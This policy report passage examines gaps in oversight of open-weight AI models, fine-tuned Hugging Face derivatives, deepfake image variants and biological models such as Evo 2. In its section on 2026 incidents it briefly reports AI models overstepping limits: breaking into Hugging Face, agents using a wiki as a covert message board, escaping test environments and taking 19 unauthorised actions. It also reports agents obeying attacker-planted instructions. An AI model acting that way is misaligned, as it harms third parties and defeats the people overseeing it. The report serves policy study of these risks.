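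These decisions suggest that alarm about the leading models can influence companies whose models trail them. But Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, a company may release any hacking ability that a leading laboratory's model already has. K3's weights also remain available, regardless of what Moonshot removed from its successor.

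China's government could impose firmer limits. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) describes draft export controls from October that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. But in June the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer expect to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals.

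### Copying from the leaders

Watching the leading developers would reveal more about others if the others were copying from them. American laboratories have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. DeepSeek acknowledges in its V3 report that it distilled reasoning skills from one of its own R1 models, but this neither supports nor disproves the accusations.

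If the accusations are right, the leading laboratories hold useful evidence about their competitors, because anyone who distils a closed model has to send it a very large number of requests. The laboratories may also be able to slow the spread of particular skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This may be because closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a copier with few good examples to learn from. That would fit K3 lagging further behind in hacking than in general ability, but the evidence is thin.

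### American companies that use Chinese models

Some American companies use these models. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor has built on Kimi. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% after January 2025, according to CAISI. AISI points out that part of the appeal is that a company can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to its own tasks and pay only for the computing. The Commerce Secretary, presenting CAISI's results on DeepSeek, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

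A model's nationality is poor evidence that it is dangerous, but CAISI found a more specific reason for concern about DeepSeek's 2025 models. Software agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. If this happens, the company running the agent may not have an AI developer's reporting duties, and DeepSeek may never hear of the incident.

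### Where the 2026 incidents came from

Yet most of the serious incidents that became public in 2026 came from the biggest laboratories. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI recorded during its tests.

This is evidence for watching the leading developers. The incidents happened regardless of who was monitoring, and they fit what evaluators know about the models' abilities. A model needs considerable skill to escape a test environment and attack another company. In the simulated break-in, the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, compared with 17 for K3. Large laboratories also run their newest models internally before anyone else has them.

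Victims can partly check the pattern. Hugging Face could count thousands of hacking actions on its own systems without relying on OpenAI's records. If other developers' models had been attacking companies on a similar scale, some victims would probably have noticed.

A victim who notices an attack may not be able to tell which model the attacker used. OpenAI can search its own logs, but Z.ai has no logs from a copy of GLM-5.3 running on somebody else's computer. AISI's 19 actions came only from tests of large companies' models.

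A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If each incident has a probability p of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that none of n incidents does is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose an incident at a large laboratory has a 50% chance of becoming public, and an incident involving a downloaded model has a 2% chance. If there were 34 incidents involving downloaded models, the chance that none would become public is about 50%. For 34 incidents at large laboratories, the chance is less than one in ten billion. The lack of public incidents involving open models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, even though the known incidents are strong evidence that the leading developers need oversight.

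Some of these models would also do little to stop an attacker. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially harmful biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on an evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. People who use such a model to attack someone have strong reasons not to disclose it.

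## Fine-tuned copies of open-weight models

When a company publishes a model's weights, other people soon publish their own versions, mostly on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, counted 1,922,385 models there on 8 August 2025. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) reports 2,556,240 by 3 February 2026, and Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, gives a total of 3,265,679 on 23 November 2026. The site gained about 3,500 models a day until February and about 2,400 a day after that. Very few of the people who upload them have reporting duties under the laws described so far.

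### Families of models

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to make a derivative. An adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. A quantised copy stores the weights less precisely so it can run on cheaper hardware. A merge combines the weights of several models.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) builds family trees from the labels that uploaders attached to 1.86 million models. The tree that starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 147 members. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own, but the tree reaches five generations. Some families have nearly 40 generations.

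Many of the people who fine-tune open-weight models do not belong to an organisation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that unaffiliated users' models accounted for 39% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up from 17% in the years to 2022. Companies' share fell from about 70% to 37% over the same period.

Downloads are far more concentrated than uploads. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, out of 1.88 million, accounted for about half of all downloads. The more than one million models with fewer than 200 downloads each made up only 2.4% of the total. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models for easier use accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. An official could therefore cover about half of all downloads by examining a few thousand models. Those models might account for a much smaller share of the harm, because an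 attacker needs to download a model only once.

Most derivatives also start from a few model families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and the derivatives that name them as a parent. The share of new derivatives based on Alibaba's Qwen models grew from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by which time the share based on Meta's Llama models had fallen to 11%. An American law that gave duties to original developers would have to reach Alibaba, a Chinese company, to affect most new derivatives.

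The popular base models are also small. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a model with 8 billion parameters would need to train on about 2,100 trillion tokens, roughly 140 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

### Tracing a copy to its parent

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but it doesn't require this or check what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that over 60% of the site's models have no documented parent. Some of these are original models with no parent, so the number with an undocumented parent is unknown.

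Researchers can trace some fine-tuned models to their parent models using model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that lists every model name in a card. The list included the correct parent in 54% of 2,055 cases.

A model's weights are stronger evidence of its origin, because ordinary fine-tuning changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples a model's weights and compares them with those of known base models. In a small test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches in 107 other comparisons.

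Ritch compared models' weights with those of the parents their uploaders had declared. The comparison contradicted two of the 101 declared parents, and a handful of other models were closer to a different relative than to the parent listed. In this sample, uploaders who named a parent were usually right or nearly right, which suggests that missing parent labels are a bigger problem than false ones.

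The method is also cheap. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models with 8 billion parameters each costs about $30, not counting download time. At that rate, checking all 441,895 text-generation models on Hugging Face against a list of known base models would cost about $13,000.

A regulator could use a tool that identifies which model another was derived from to settle disputes as well as to fill in missing records of models' origins. In 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived one of its Pangu models from Qwen. Huawei denied it, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

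These tools cannot detect distillation, because it does not copy the stronger model's weights. Long retraining can make a derivative look almost unrelated to its parent. Ritch did not test the method against people who deliberately disguise a model's origin, and other researchers have defeated earlier methods of this kind. The tools also need access to the weights, so they cannot be used on copies that people keep private.

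### Lost licences and thinner documentation

Information also disappears as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found a change in 15% of them (about 48,000). The changes mostly removed restrictions. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, bans some uses and requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on its terms. Derivatives that replace this licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such limits on use.

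Derivatives also have less documentation than their parent models, whose model cards are about twice as long on average. About 30% of derivatives have cards labeled as automatically generated.

Jewitt and colleagues looked for the licence documents of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence, meaning one that allows almost any use if the user keeps certain notices. The full licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models. Even among applications built on models with complete documents, only 5.75% kept the required notice.

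These findings count against any safety plan that depends on each developer passing instructions to the next. For example, if Developer D's original supplier warns customers to add safeguards before using its model in medicine, someone who later modifies D's copy may never see the warning. A missing licence file does not make a model dangerous, however, and many developers probably assume that the label is enough.

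### Image models that imitate real people

The best measurements of harm from derivatives concern deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), examined versions of image models that people had trained to reproduce a particular person's likeness. It relied on names, tags, descriptions and download counts, without generating any images.

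The paper's largest count covers Civitai, a site for sharing image models, from its launch in November 2022 to December 2024. It also includes a hand-labelled sample of variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open-weight image models. The sample excludes variants that few people used.

| | Civitai variants tagged "Celebrity" | Stable Diffusion and Flux sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Civitai | Civitai and Hugging Face |
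| Variants examined | 34,439 | 15,349 |
| Variants imitating real people | Almost all | About 2,080 |
| Downloads of those variants | 14.9 million | 1.48 million in total on Civitai; 78,000 a month on Hugging Face |
| Targets | 97 of the 100 most downloaded depict women | 96% depict women |

The average "Celebrity" variant had about 430 downloads. Nobody knows how many images this produced, since a download may go unused or produce thousands. The "Celebrity" tag doesn't prove sexual use. About 14.5% of these variants also had the tag "sexy", and very few had more explicit tags, although Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid those.

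The researchers saw no sign that the people depicted had consented. Some were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The study missed whatever people shared in private groups, so its figures are a poor measure of how many abusive images exist. They are still good evidence that the means to make such images were widely available.

Of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded a "Celebrity" variant, about half uploaded only one. The other half uploaded 96% of the variants, with a single account uploading 975.

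None of these uploaders would have had to tell a regulator about their work under the American laws described earlier. They also used far too little compute to become model providers under the EU's one-third rule.

### What hosts and lawmakers did next

Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, yet the Oxford sample included almost 200 such models from the site. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive portrayals of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by posting innocent sample images.

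Civitai also let users offer "bounties" for content, some of them for a real person's likeness. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice on some of these requests that permitted only non-sexual images and let the person depicted ask for removal. People can use that remedy only if they find out about the request.

Pressure from payment companies led to a much bigger change. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai lost its credit card processor in May 2025. The same month, Civitai banned models of real people, citing payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In July, a similar site, Tensor.Art, announced what it called temporary restrictions on celebrity and pornographic models.

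Users had already begun saving the Civitai models. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face in an organised effort, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the Oxford study's "Celebrity" count. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* accused the company of not living up to its stated values.

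Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the images, not the models. When Hawkins and colleagues wrote, Britain's Online Safety Act prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes but not making them, which the government had said it intended to criminalise. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws help victims after someone publishes a picture, but they do not require anyone to look for the models that produced it.

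### Harms that need a powerful model and harms that do not

Making a convincing picture of a real person does not require a frontier model. People were already sharing Stable Diffusion variants for this purpose in 2022. Closely monitoring the leading laboratories would give no warning of this harm, because the necessary models are old and freely available.

Better models still make such harms worse. Flux came out in August 2024, and by about the end of that year, variants of it made to depict real people had been downloaded 722,000 times on Civitai. Similar variants of Stable Diffusion, which had been available for much longer, had 759,000 downloads.

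Advanced hacking is different because it depends on what the original model can do. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's training to refuse dangerous requests and improve particular skills, but it does not usually turn a weak model into a leading one. By the estimate cited earlier, improvements after the main training run can have the same effect as 5 to 30 times the compute. For DeepSeek's V3, that would be equivalent to between 1.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but most people who fine-tune models lack the skill or data to achieve gains that large.

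Weakening a model's safeguards takes much less work than adding abilities, and a developer can do it by accident while training a model for a harmless purpose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that the riskiest modifications need almost no computing power, so rules based on the size of a change don't cover them.

Officials could learn a good deal about hacking risks by testing the base models from which most derivatives start, both with and without their safeguards. That would take far less work than testing each derivative. They would learn little new about deepfakes this way, because any competent image model can make them. To measure the harm from deepfakes, officials need to watch the places where people share model variants and images.

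### Three ways to regulate modifiers

A policymaker could impose duties on whoever modifies a model or on its original developer, or rely on guidance and existing liability law. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares these options. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's foundation model by fine-tuning it, connecting it to other software or using some other technique.

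The law could directly require modifiers to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents, but modifiers are numerous and varied, which makes this difficult. Spending just ten minutes on each new Hugging Face model, at 2,400 models a day, would occupy about 50 officials working eight-hour days. The EU AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest criteria for selecting only the modifiers likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

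Such a rule could work for Developer D, a firm with an address. D could check whether its copy still refuses dangerous requests and report serious incidents to officials. A full risk assessment would be harder, because D knows little about how the original developer trained and tested the model. The rule would do little about someone who uploads models under a false name, since officials would first have to identify them.

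Criminal law can target models by their purpose instead of their size. Williams and colleagues cite a British bill that creates an offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. Such a law applies regardless of how much compute the developer used, but the police still need to identify a suspect.

If the original developer bears the duties, regulators don't need to find everyone who modifies the model. A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model on its own servers can inspect their training data, refuse a job or close an account. It has none of these controls over a model whose weights it has released. Before release, it can test how dangerous the model becomes when someone removes its safeguards, and withhold the weights if the danger is too great. It can also try to make the safeguards harder to remove, but according to Gomes, the UK's AI Security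 Institute has found current techniques for this insufficient.

Under this option, officials would learn something about D's copy, and about anonymous copies, without anyone having to find them. It would do nothing about models that are already public. It also depends on governments having some influence over the developers of popular base models, which now come mainly from China. Williams and colleagues add that a regulator might have no power to step in when the original developer's precautions fail, and that developers might respond by restricting useful modifications too heavily.

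Voluntary guidance and liability law would be the least burdensome options for small firms. A small firm might follow good advice to avoid losing customers or being sued. But someone who anonymously makes deepfakes of a classmate has no such reason to follow guidance, and the classmate cannot sue without knowing who made them. Liability also works badly when the person responsible cannot pay damages.

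Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone and some duties for original developers. They also recommend that governments monitor modifiers and prepare targeted rules for those who can still create unacceptable risks. This order makes sense for harms that depend on a powerful base model. It helps much less with deepfakes, where the harm is already common and the modifiers are often hard to identify.

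### The case for openness

Supporters of open models object that many proposed rules assume one company controls a product from creation to use. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open-weight AI. Slater (2026) reports in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the signatories asked for targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions. Besides offering privacy and flexibility, open models let people keep using a tool if its supplier changes course.

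Rules for everyone who modifies an image model would cover a lot of harmless activity, and would mostly affect people who had not made variants that imitate real people. In the Oxford sample, only 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants did this, although the figure for Flux was 29%.

Slater argues that a developer's duties should match what it knows and can control, and illustrates this with California's Digital Age Assurance Act. The act, passed in 2025, requires makers of operating systems to ask for a user's age and pass an age range to apps. That is practical for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers who maintain a version of the free operating system Linux may have no accounts for their users. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code.

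After open-source developers complained, legislators revised the rules in a 2026 bill. The revised rules cover complete consumer apps and operating systems, but not the software components inside them. They also exclude anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

The law concerns age checks, not AI models, but the developers' argument applies to both. D cannot monitor everyone who copies its model, and a law requiring it to would probably just stop D from publishing anything. But the exemption's wording would be a poor template for AI. A deepfake uploader could qualify by choosing a permissive licence, and uploaders already often change licences without the right to do so. An AI law would do better to base an exemption on what the developer did and knew.

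Another objection is that restrictions push people elsewhere. Gomes argues that limiting open weights without a supervised alternative would move users to informal channels and foreign suppliers that regulators can see even less of, and would hurt countries that lack the hardware to train their own models. The move from Civitai to Hugging Face is a small example of this displacement. But Hugging Face is also a large public site, and journalists soon found the models there, which weakens the example as evidence against restrictions.

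### Acting at hosts and payment companies

Hosts are a more practical point of control than individual modifiers because there are only a few large ones, they have known owners, and they can see which accounts upload what. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that hosts enforce their own rules, ban repeat offenders and require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person. Because about 1,400 accounts uploaded 96% of the "Celebrity" variants, banning the most active ones could have a large effect, though it might not last if their owners opened new accounts.

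There is some evidence that enforcement works. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and the Oxford researchers found no models on the site meant for realistic images of minors. A host could also serve as a kind of registry by reporting its most popular derivatives to a regulator.

Payment companies can act even faster, as Civitai's change of policy showed. But they aren't accountable to voters, and their demands can go well beyond illegal material. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes them as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online. Tensor.Art restricted pornographic models in general, including lawful ones that depicted nobody real. A law that specified exactly what hosts must remove, with a right of appeal, would be slower but fairer.

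Hosts and payment companies cannot recall a model that people have already saved, and they see only what people share. If a developer downloads an open-weight model and runs a modified copy on its own computers, the host has a record of the download but no sign that the modified copy exists.

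## Biological models built by universities and small teams

Some AI models work with DNA and proteins instead of ordinary language. They can speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, but a few could help someone make a disease-causing organism more dangerous. Universities build most of them, and AI laws often leave them out because they are not general-purpose.

### What the models do and who builds them

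Scientists write DNA and proteins as strings of letters, one for each chemical unit in the chain. A model can learn the patterns in these strings much as a language model learns patterns in text. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its string. ProGen designs new proteins to meet a user's requirements. Genome models learn from the DNA of many species and can estimate whether a mutation causes disease or write new DNA. Other models predict how easily a virus will spread or resist a drug. These predictions are useful for public health but have obvious potential for misuse.

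Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, found that universities produce the vast majority. Companies are more prominent among the 72 models it classes as notable, a group that includes large language models. The researchers searched published papers, so they could see little of what drug companies build for their own use.

University developers publish under their own names, which makes them much easier to find than anonymous fine-tuners on model-sharing sites. But officials who find a university developer may have no legal basis for asking about risks. A model that generates only DNA sequences would probably fall outside the general-purpose category in both California and the EU, even if its developer had used 10^27 FLOP to train it.

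### The lower threshold in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's 2023 order set a lower reporting threshold for biological models. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duties applied to any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, compared with 10^26 for other models.

The order did not explain why the biological figure was a thousand times lower. A likely reason is that the general threshold would have covered no biological models at all. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred of them soon after the order. The most compute-intensive, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had 100 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens:

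C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is six times the biological threshold but only 0.6% of the general one. Over a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the biological threshold, so xTrimoPGLM-100B was near the top of the field. But it came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, and the Commerce Department would have struggled to make them report.

The word "primarily" left a gap in the reporting requirement. A language model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses about 10 trillion tokens of training data. Public databases hold roughly 7 billion protein sequences, and if each took 300 tokens, they would make up about a fifth of that data. A developer could have trained the model on all of these sequences without having to report it, because most of the training data would not have been biological.

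The order may also have missed universities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) mentions only "companies" in its summary of which developers had to report on models. The duty to report large computing clusters also covered individuals and "other organizations or entities". Developer E, a university laboratory, used 20 times the threshold compute but could have argued that it was not a company.

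That document, a proposed rule from September 2024, would have required quarterly reports from developers above the general threshold. It left biological models to "a separate survey". President Trump revoked the order four months later, and it is unclear whether the bureau ever sent out the survey.

No federal rule has restored the biological threshold. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, accepts that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* argues that CAISI, the government's testing body, should evaluate the very few biological models whose risks match those of frontier systems. The FRONTIER Act would not require this, and the classified benchmark behind the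 2026 voluntary review measures hacking ability.

### Surveys of safeguards and dangerous abilities

In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov described Epoch AI's data on more than 360 biological models. They prioritized recent models that led the field in ability, scale or scientific influence. Fewer than 3% had any safeguards, such as filtering the training data, evaluating risks, refusing some requests or restricting access. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

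Epoch AI's 2026 survey covers models released since September 2024. Its researchers collected about 34,000 papers and used language models to select the relevant ones and extract details. They found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but 1.4% of the others, or about 17 of more than 1,100. Across all the models, 3.2% had documented safeguards and only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release.

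Many of the models without safeguards may not need any, since a tool that predicts whether a drug will bind to its target is of little use to most attackers. The survey could also have missed some safeguards. The researchers checked by hand every model that their software had marked as having one, which removed false positives but did not find safeguards the software had missed.

The Global Risk Index, a 2025 project by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, tried to identify the most important AI-enabled biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the reviewers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, mostly by searching the scientific literature. They shortlisted 367 that might have leading capabilities and assessed 57, chosen to represent different tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. They scored each tool on its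 misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability combined.

| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Over 60% of the Red tools, at least eight, are open source. The reviewers selected the 57 tools for advanced abilities, so the share of Red tools among all 1,131 is probably far below 23%. A regulator examining only the most worrying tools might have a fairly short list.

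The list would need frequent updates, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. According to its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, RAND is developing a successor that will search for new tools automatically and give governments more detailed assessments than it gives the public. Developers will also be able to enter a model's characteristics and get an estimate of its risk.

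### Evo 2

The genome model Evo 2 is a real counterpart to developer E's model. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with the chip company Nvidia and scientists at several universities. They released it in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper describing it a year later.

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) gives the size of the training data as 9 trillion DNA base pairs, each of which is one token. The larger version has 40 billion parameters:

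C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The Johns Hopkins guide gives almost the same figure, 2.25 × 10^24. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* paper describes the model as the largest fully open biological model at its release. People have downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone, and the training data more than 48,000 times.

The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. In their tests, this made the model worse at modelling human viruses, and the proteins it generated for dangerous viruses were "effectively random". Few developers of biological models do this much, and Epoch AI warns that other people can fine-tune a model with public weights to recover an ability that its developer tried to leave out.

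| Regime | Evo 2's position |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | About 22 times the biological threshold, though its non-profit developer may not have counted as a company |
| SB 53 and its copies | No duties: about one forty-fourth of the threshold, and probably not general-purpose |
| 2026 voluntary federal review | Excluded as an open model |
| FRONTIER Act | No duties, for the same reasons as under SB 53 |
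| EU AI Act | Probably no duties for the model, because it generates neither language nor images |

The president revoked the 2023 order only a month before Evo 2's release, so the Arc Institute must have done much of the work on it while the order was in force. Even so, nearly everything the public knows about the model's risks comes from tests that its developers chose to run and publish.

Biological models are unlikely to grow past the general thresholds soon. Evo 2 used about 3.75 times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which finished training about 20 months earlier. If the compute used to train the largest models kept growing at that rate, it would reach 10^26 FLOP around 2029. Two models are a weak basis for a forecast, but Villalobos and Atanasov also found that growth slowed after 2021.

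Compute may also be a poor guide to danger in this field. Epoch AI judges that biological models are limited more by the supply and quality of data than by compute. By its figures, the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised biological models, so a compute threshold could cover the broad models but miss a narrow one with more worrying abilities.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024) suggests a test that considers data as well as compute. It would cover models that use very large amounts of both compute (10^26 operations, for example) and biological data, and models that use less compute but learn from especially sensitive data. Evo 2 would probably fall outside both categories, although it was far above the threshold in the 2023 order. A data-based test has a practical advantage because whoever controls a sensitive dataset can record who receives it, although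 this would not work for data that is already public.

### Help for people without laboratory skill

A dangerous design on a computer does no harm until someone makes it, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The National Academies report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that biological models still had limited accuracy in predicting how a pathogen causes disease.

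Work with Evo 2 gives some idea of the difficulty. Arc Institute scientists fine-tuned the model to design viruses that infect only bacteria, which might one day treat resistant infections. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked. That was remarkable, but the other 94% failed even though experts chose a very small virus and had a suitable laboratory.

General-purpose models may give amateurs more help than biological models, since they can explain a method or suggest why an experiment went wrong. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests provide no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It attributes the lack of evidence largely to the limits of the tests, and describes the risk as plausible.

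The two kinds of model are also starting to work together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines agents, which can plan a task and operate other software, and Zakaria expects such combinations to lower the barriers to misuse. If an amateur can use a specialised biological tool only through a leading company's agent, that company may be able to notice misuse and refuse to help. This is a good argument for concentrating on large laboratories, but it fails if the agent runs on an open-weight model or if the user is a trained biologist who does not need an agent.

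### The cost to academic science

If developers had to spend two weeks assessing each of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, the work would take about 50 years of working time in total, most of it on models that nobody considers dangerous. Assessing only the Global Risk Index's 13 Red tools at the same rate would take about six months.

A university laboratory rarely has compliance staff, and the student who trained a model may have left by the time an official asks about it. Responsibility can also be hard to assign, because at least 29% of the models with known developers involve organisations in more than one country, and about a fifth of all the models are fine-tuned versions of existing ones.

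These costs are a strong argument against a broad reporting duty, but a much weaker one against examining a few selected models. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) describes a proposal in the journal *Science* for governments to evaluate models before release if they were trained on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data. According to the proposal, such evaluations need not hamper academic freedom.

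GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* recommends that governments regularly review the scientific literature for evidence of dangerous abilities, then decide which tools to test. Officials, rather than scientists, would do the first stage of the work. But a model is often already public by the time its paper appears. Research funders could ask about risks earlier, when a laboratory applies for money, though they would miss privately funded work.

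*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a middle course between releasing a tool to everyone and keeping it private, for tools that turn out to be dangerous. Under managed access, approved researchers can use a tool while its developer keeps control of it.

### Screening DNA orders

Some protections work without anyone finding the developer. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's specification. Those companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. They can run the same checks whether the designer used Evo 2, an unknown model or no AI at all.

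Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) called for a framework to encourage such screening. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The order also called for regular stress tests of the screening systems. A funding condition could apply to a laboratory like E, which no compute threshold in current American law covers. GovAI suggests making screening mandatory, which would also cover customers without federal grants.

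Screening depends on recognising a dangerous sequence, and AI can make that harder. Zakaria cites work by Microsoft researchers who found that some AI-generated sequences could get past existing screening software. This finding led to better detection methods. Suppliers will have to keep updating their systems as biological models improve.

Another weakness of voluntary screening is that attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't check orders. If suppliers with 80% of the market check theirs, an attacker's chance of facing a check may be much lower than 80%. The last few suppliers to join therefore matter far out of proportion to their sales, and some may be in countries with no screening rules.

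RAND's August 2026 report, summarised in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), combines nine measures, including protecting biological tools and datasets, making weapon materials harder to obtain, and preparing public health services so that an attack would do less harm. Most of these would help against a developer unknown to officials, but they would do less to help officials find that developer, because a suspicious DNA order identifies the customer but usually not the model used for the design.

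## What reporting rules missed at small oil wells and compounding pharmacies

Nobody has good figures for the harm caused by AI developers who fall outside every reporting regime. Two other industries offer a partial substitute for those figures, because investigators eventually looked closely at sources that the reporting rules had left out or described badly. Small oil and gas wells turned out to emit about half of the methane from American well sites. A Massachusetts pharmacy that made drugs on a factory scale caused an outbreak that killed at least 64 people.

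### The 25,000-tonne threshold

Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects yearly methane figures from large emitters through the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. An oil or gas facility must report if it emits at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, meaning greenhouse gases with the same warming effect as that much carbon dioxide. The programme now counts a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a facility that emitted only methane would reach the threshold at about 890 tonnes.

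Hardly any single well emits enough to trigger reporting, so the rule's coverage depends on what counts as one facility. EPA (2010) compared several definitions when it proposed the rule.

| What counts as one facility | Threshold in tonnes | Facilities reporting | Share of estimated emissions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of an operator's wells in one basin | 25,000 | 1,232 | 81% |
| All of an operator's wells in one basin | 10,000 | 2,413 | 87% |
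| All of an operator's wells in one basin | 1,000 | 10,604 | 97% |
| All of an operator's wells in one field | 25,000 | 1,253 | 55% |
| One well pad | About 5,000 | About 3,300 | 6% |
| One well pad | Under 400 | Nearly 170,000 | 33% |

A basin is a geological region that can stretch across much of a state, while a field is a single deposit or group of deposits within it. EPA chose the basin over the field, which raised coverage from 55% to 81% at the same threshold and with almost the same number of reporters.

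AI laws mostly apply their compute tests to one model at a time, which is closer to counting by well pad. A company that trained 20 models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each would have used 18 times California's threshold in total without becoming a frontier developer.

EPA's figures relied on estimates of what each kind of facility emitted, and those estimates later proved too low. By those figures, 4% of facilities accounted for 81% of emissions, which seemed a very strong reason to watch mainly the largest emitters.

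### Reports based on equipment counts

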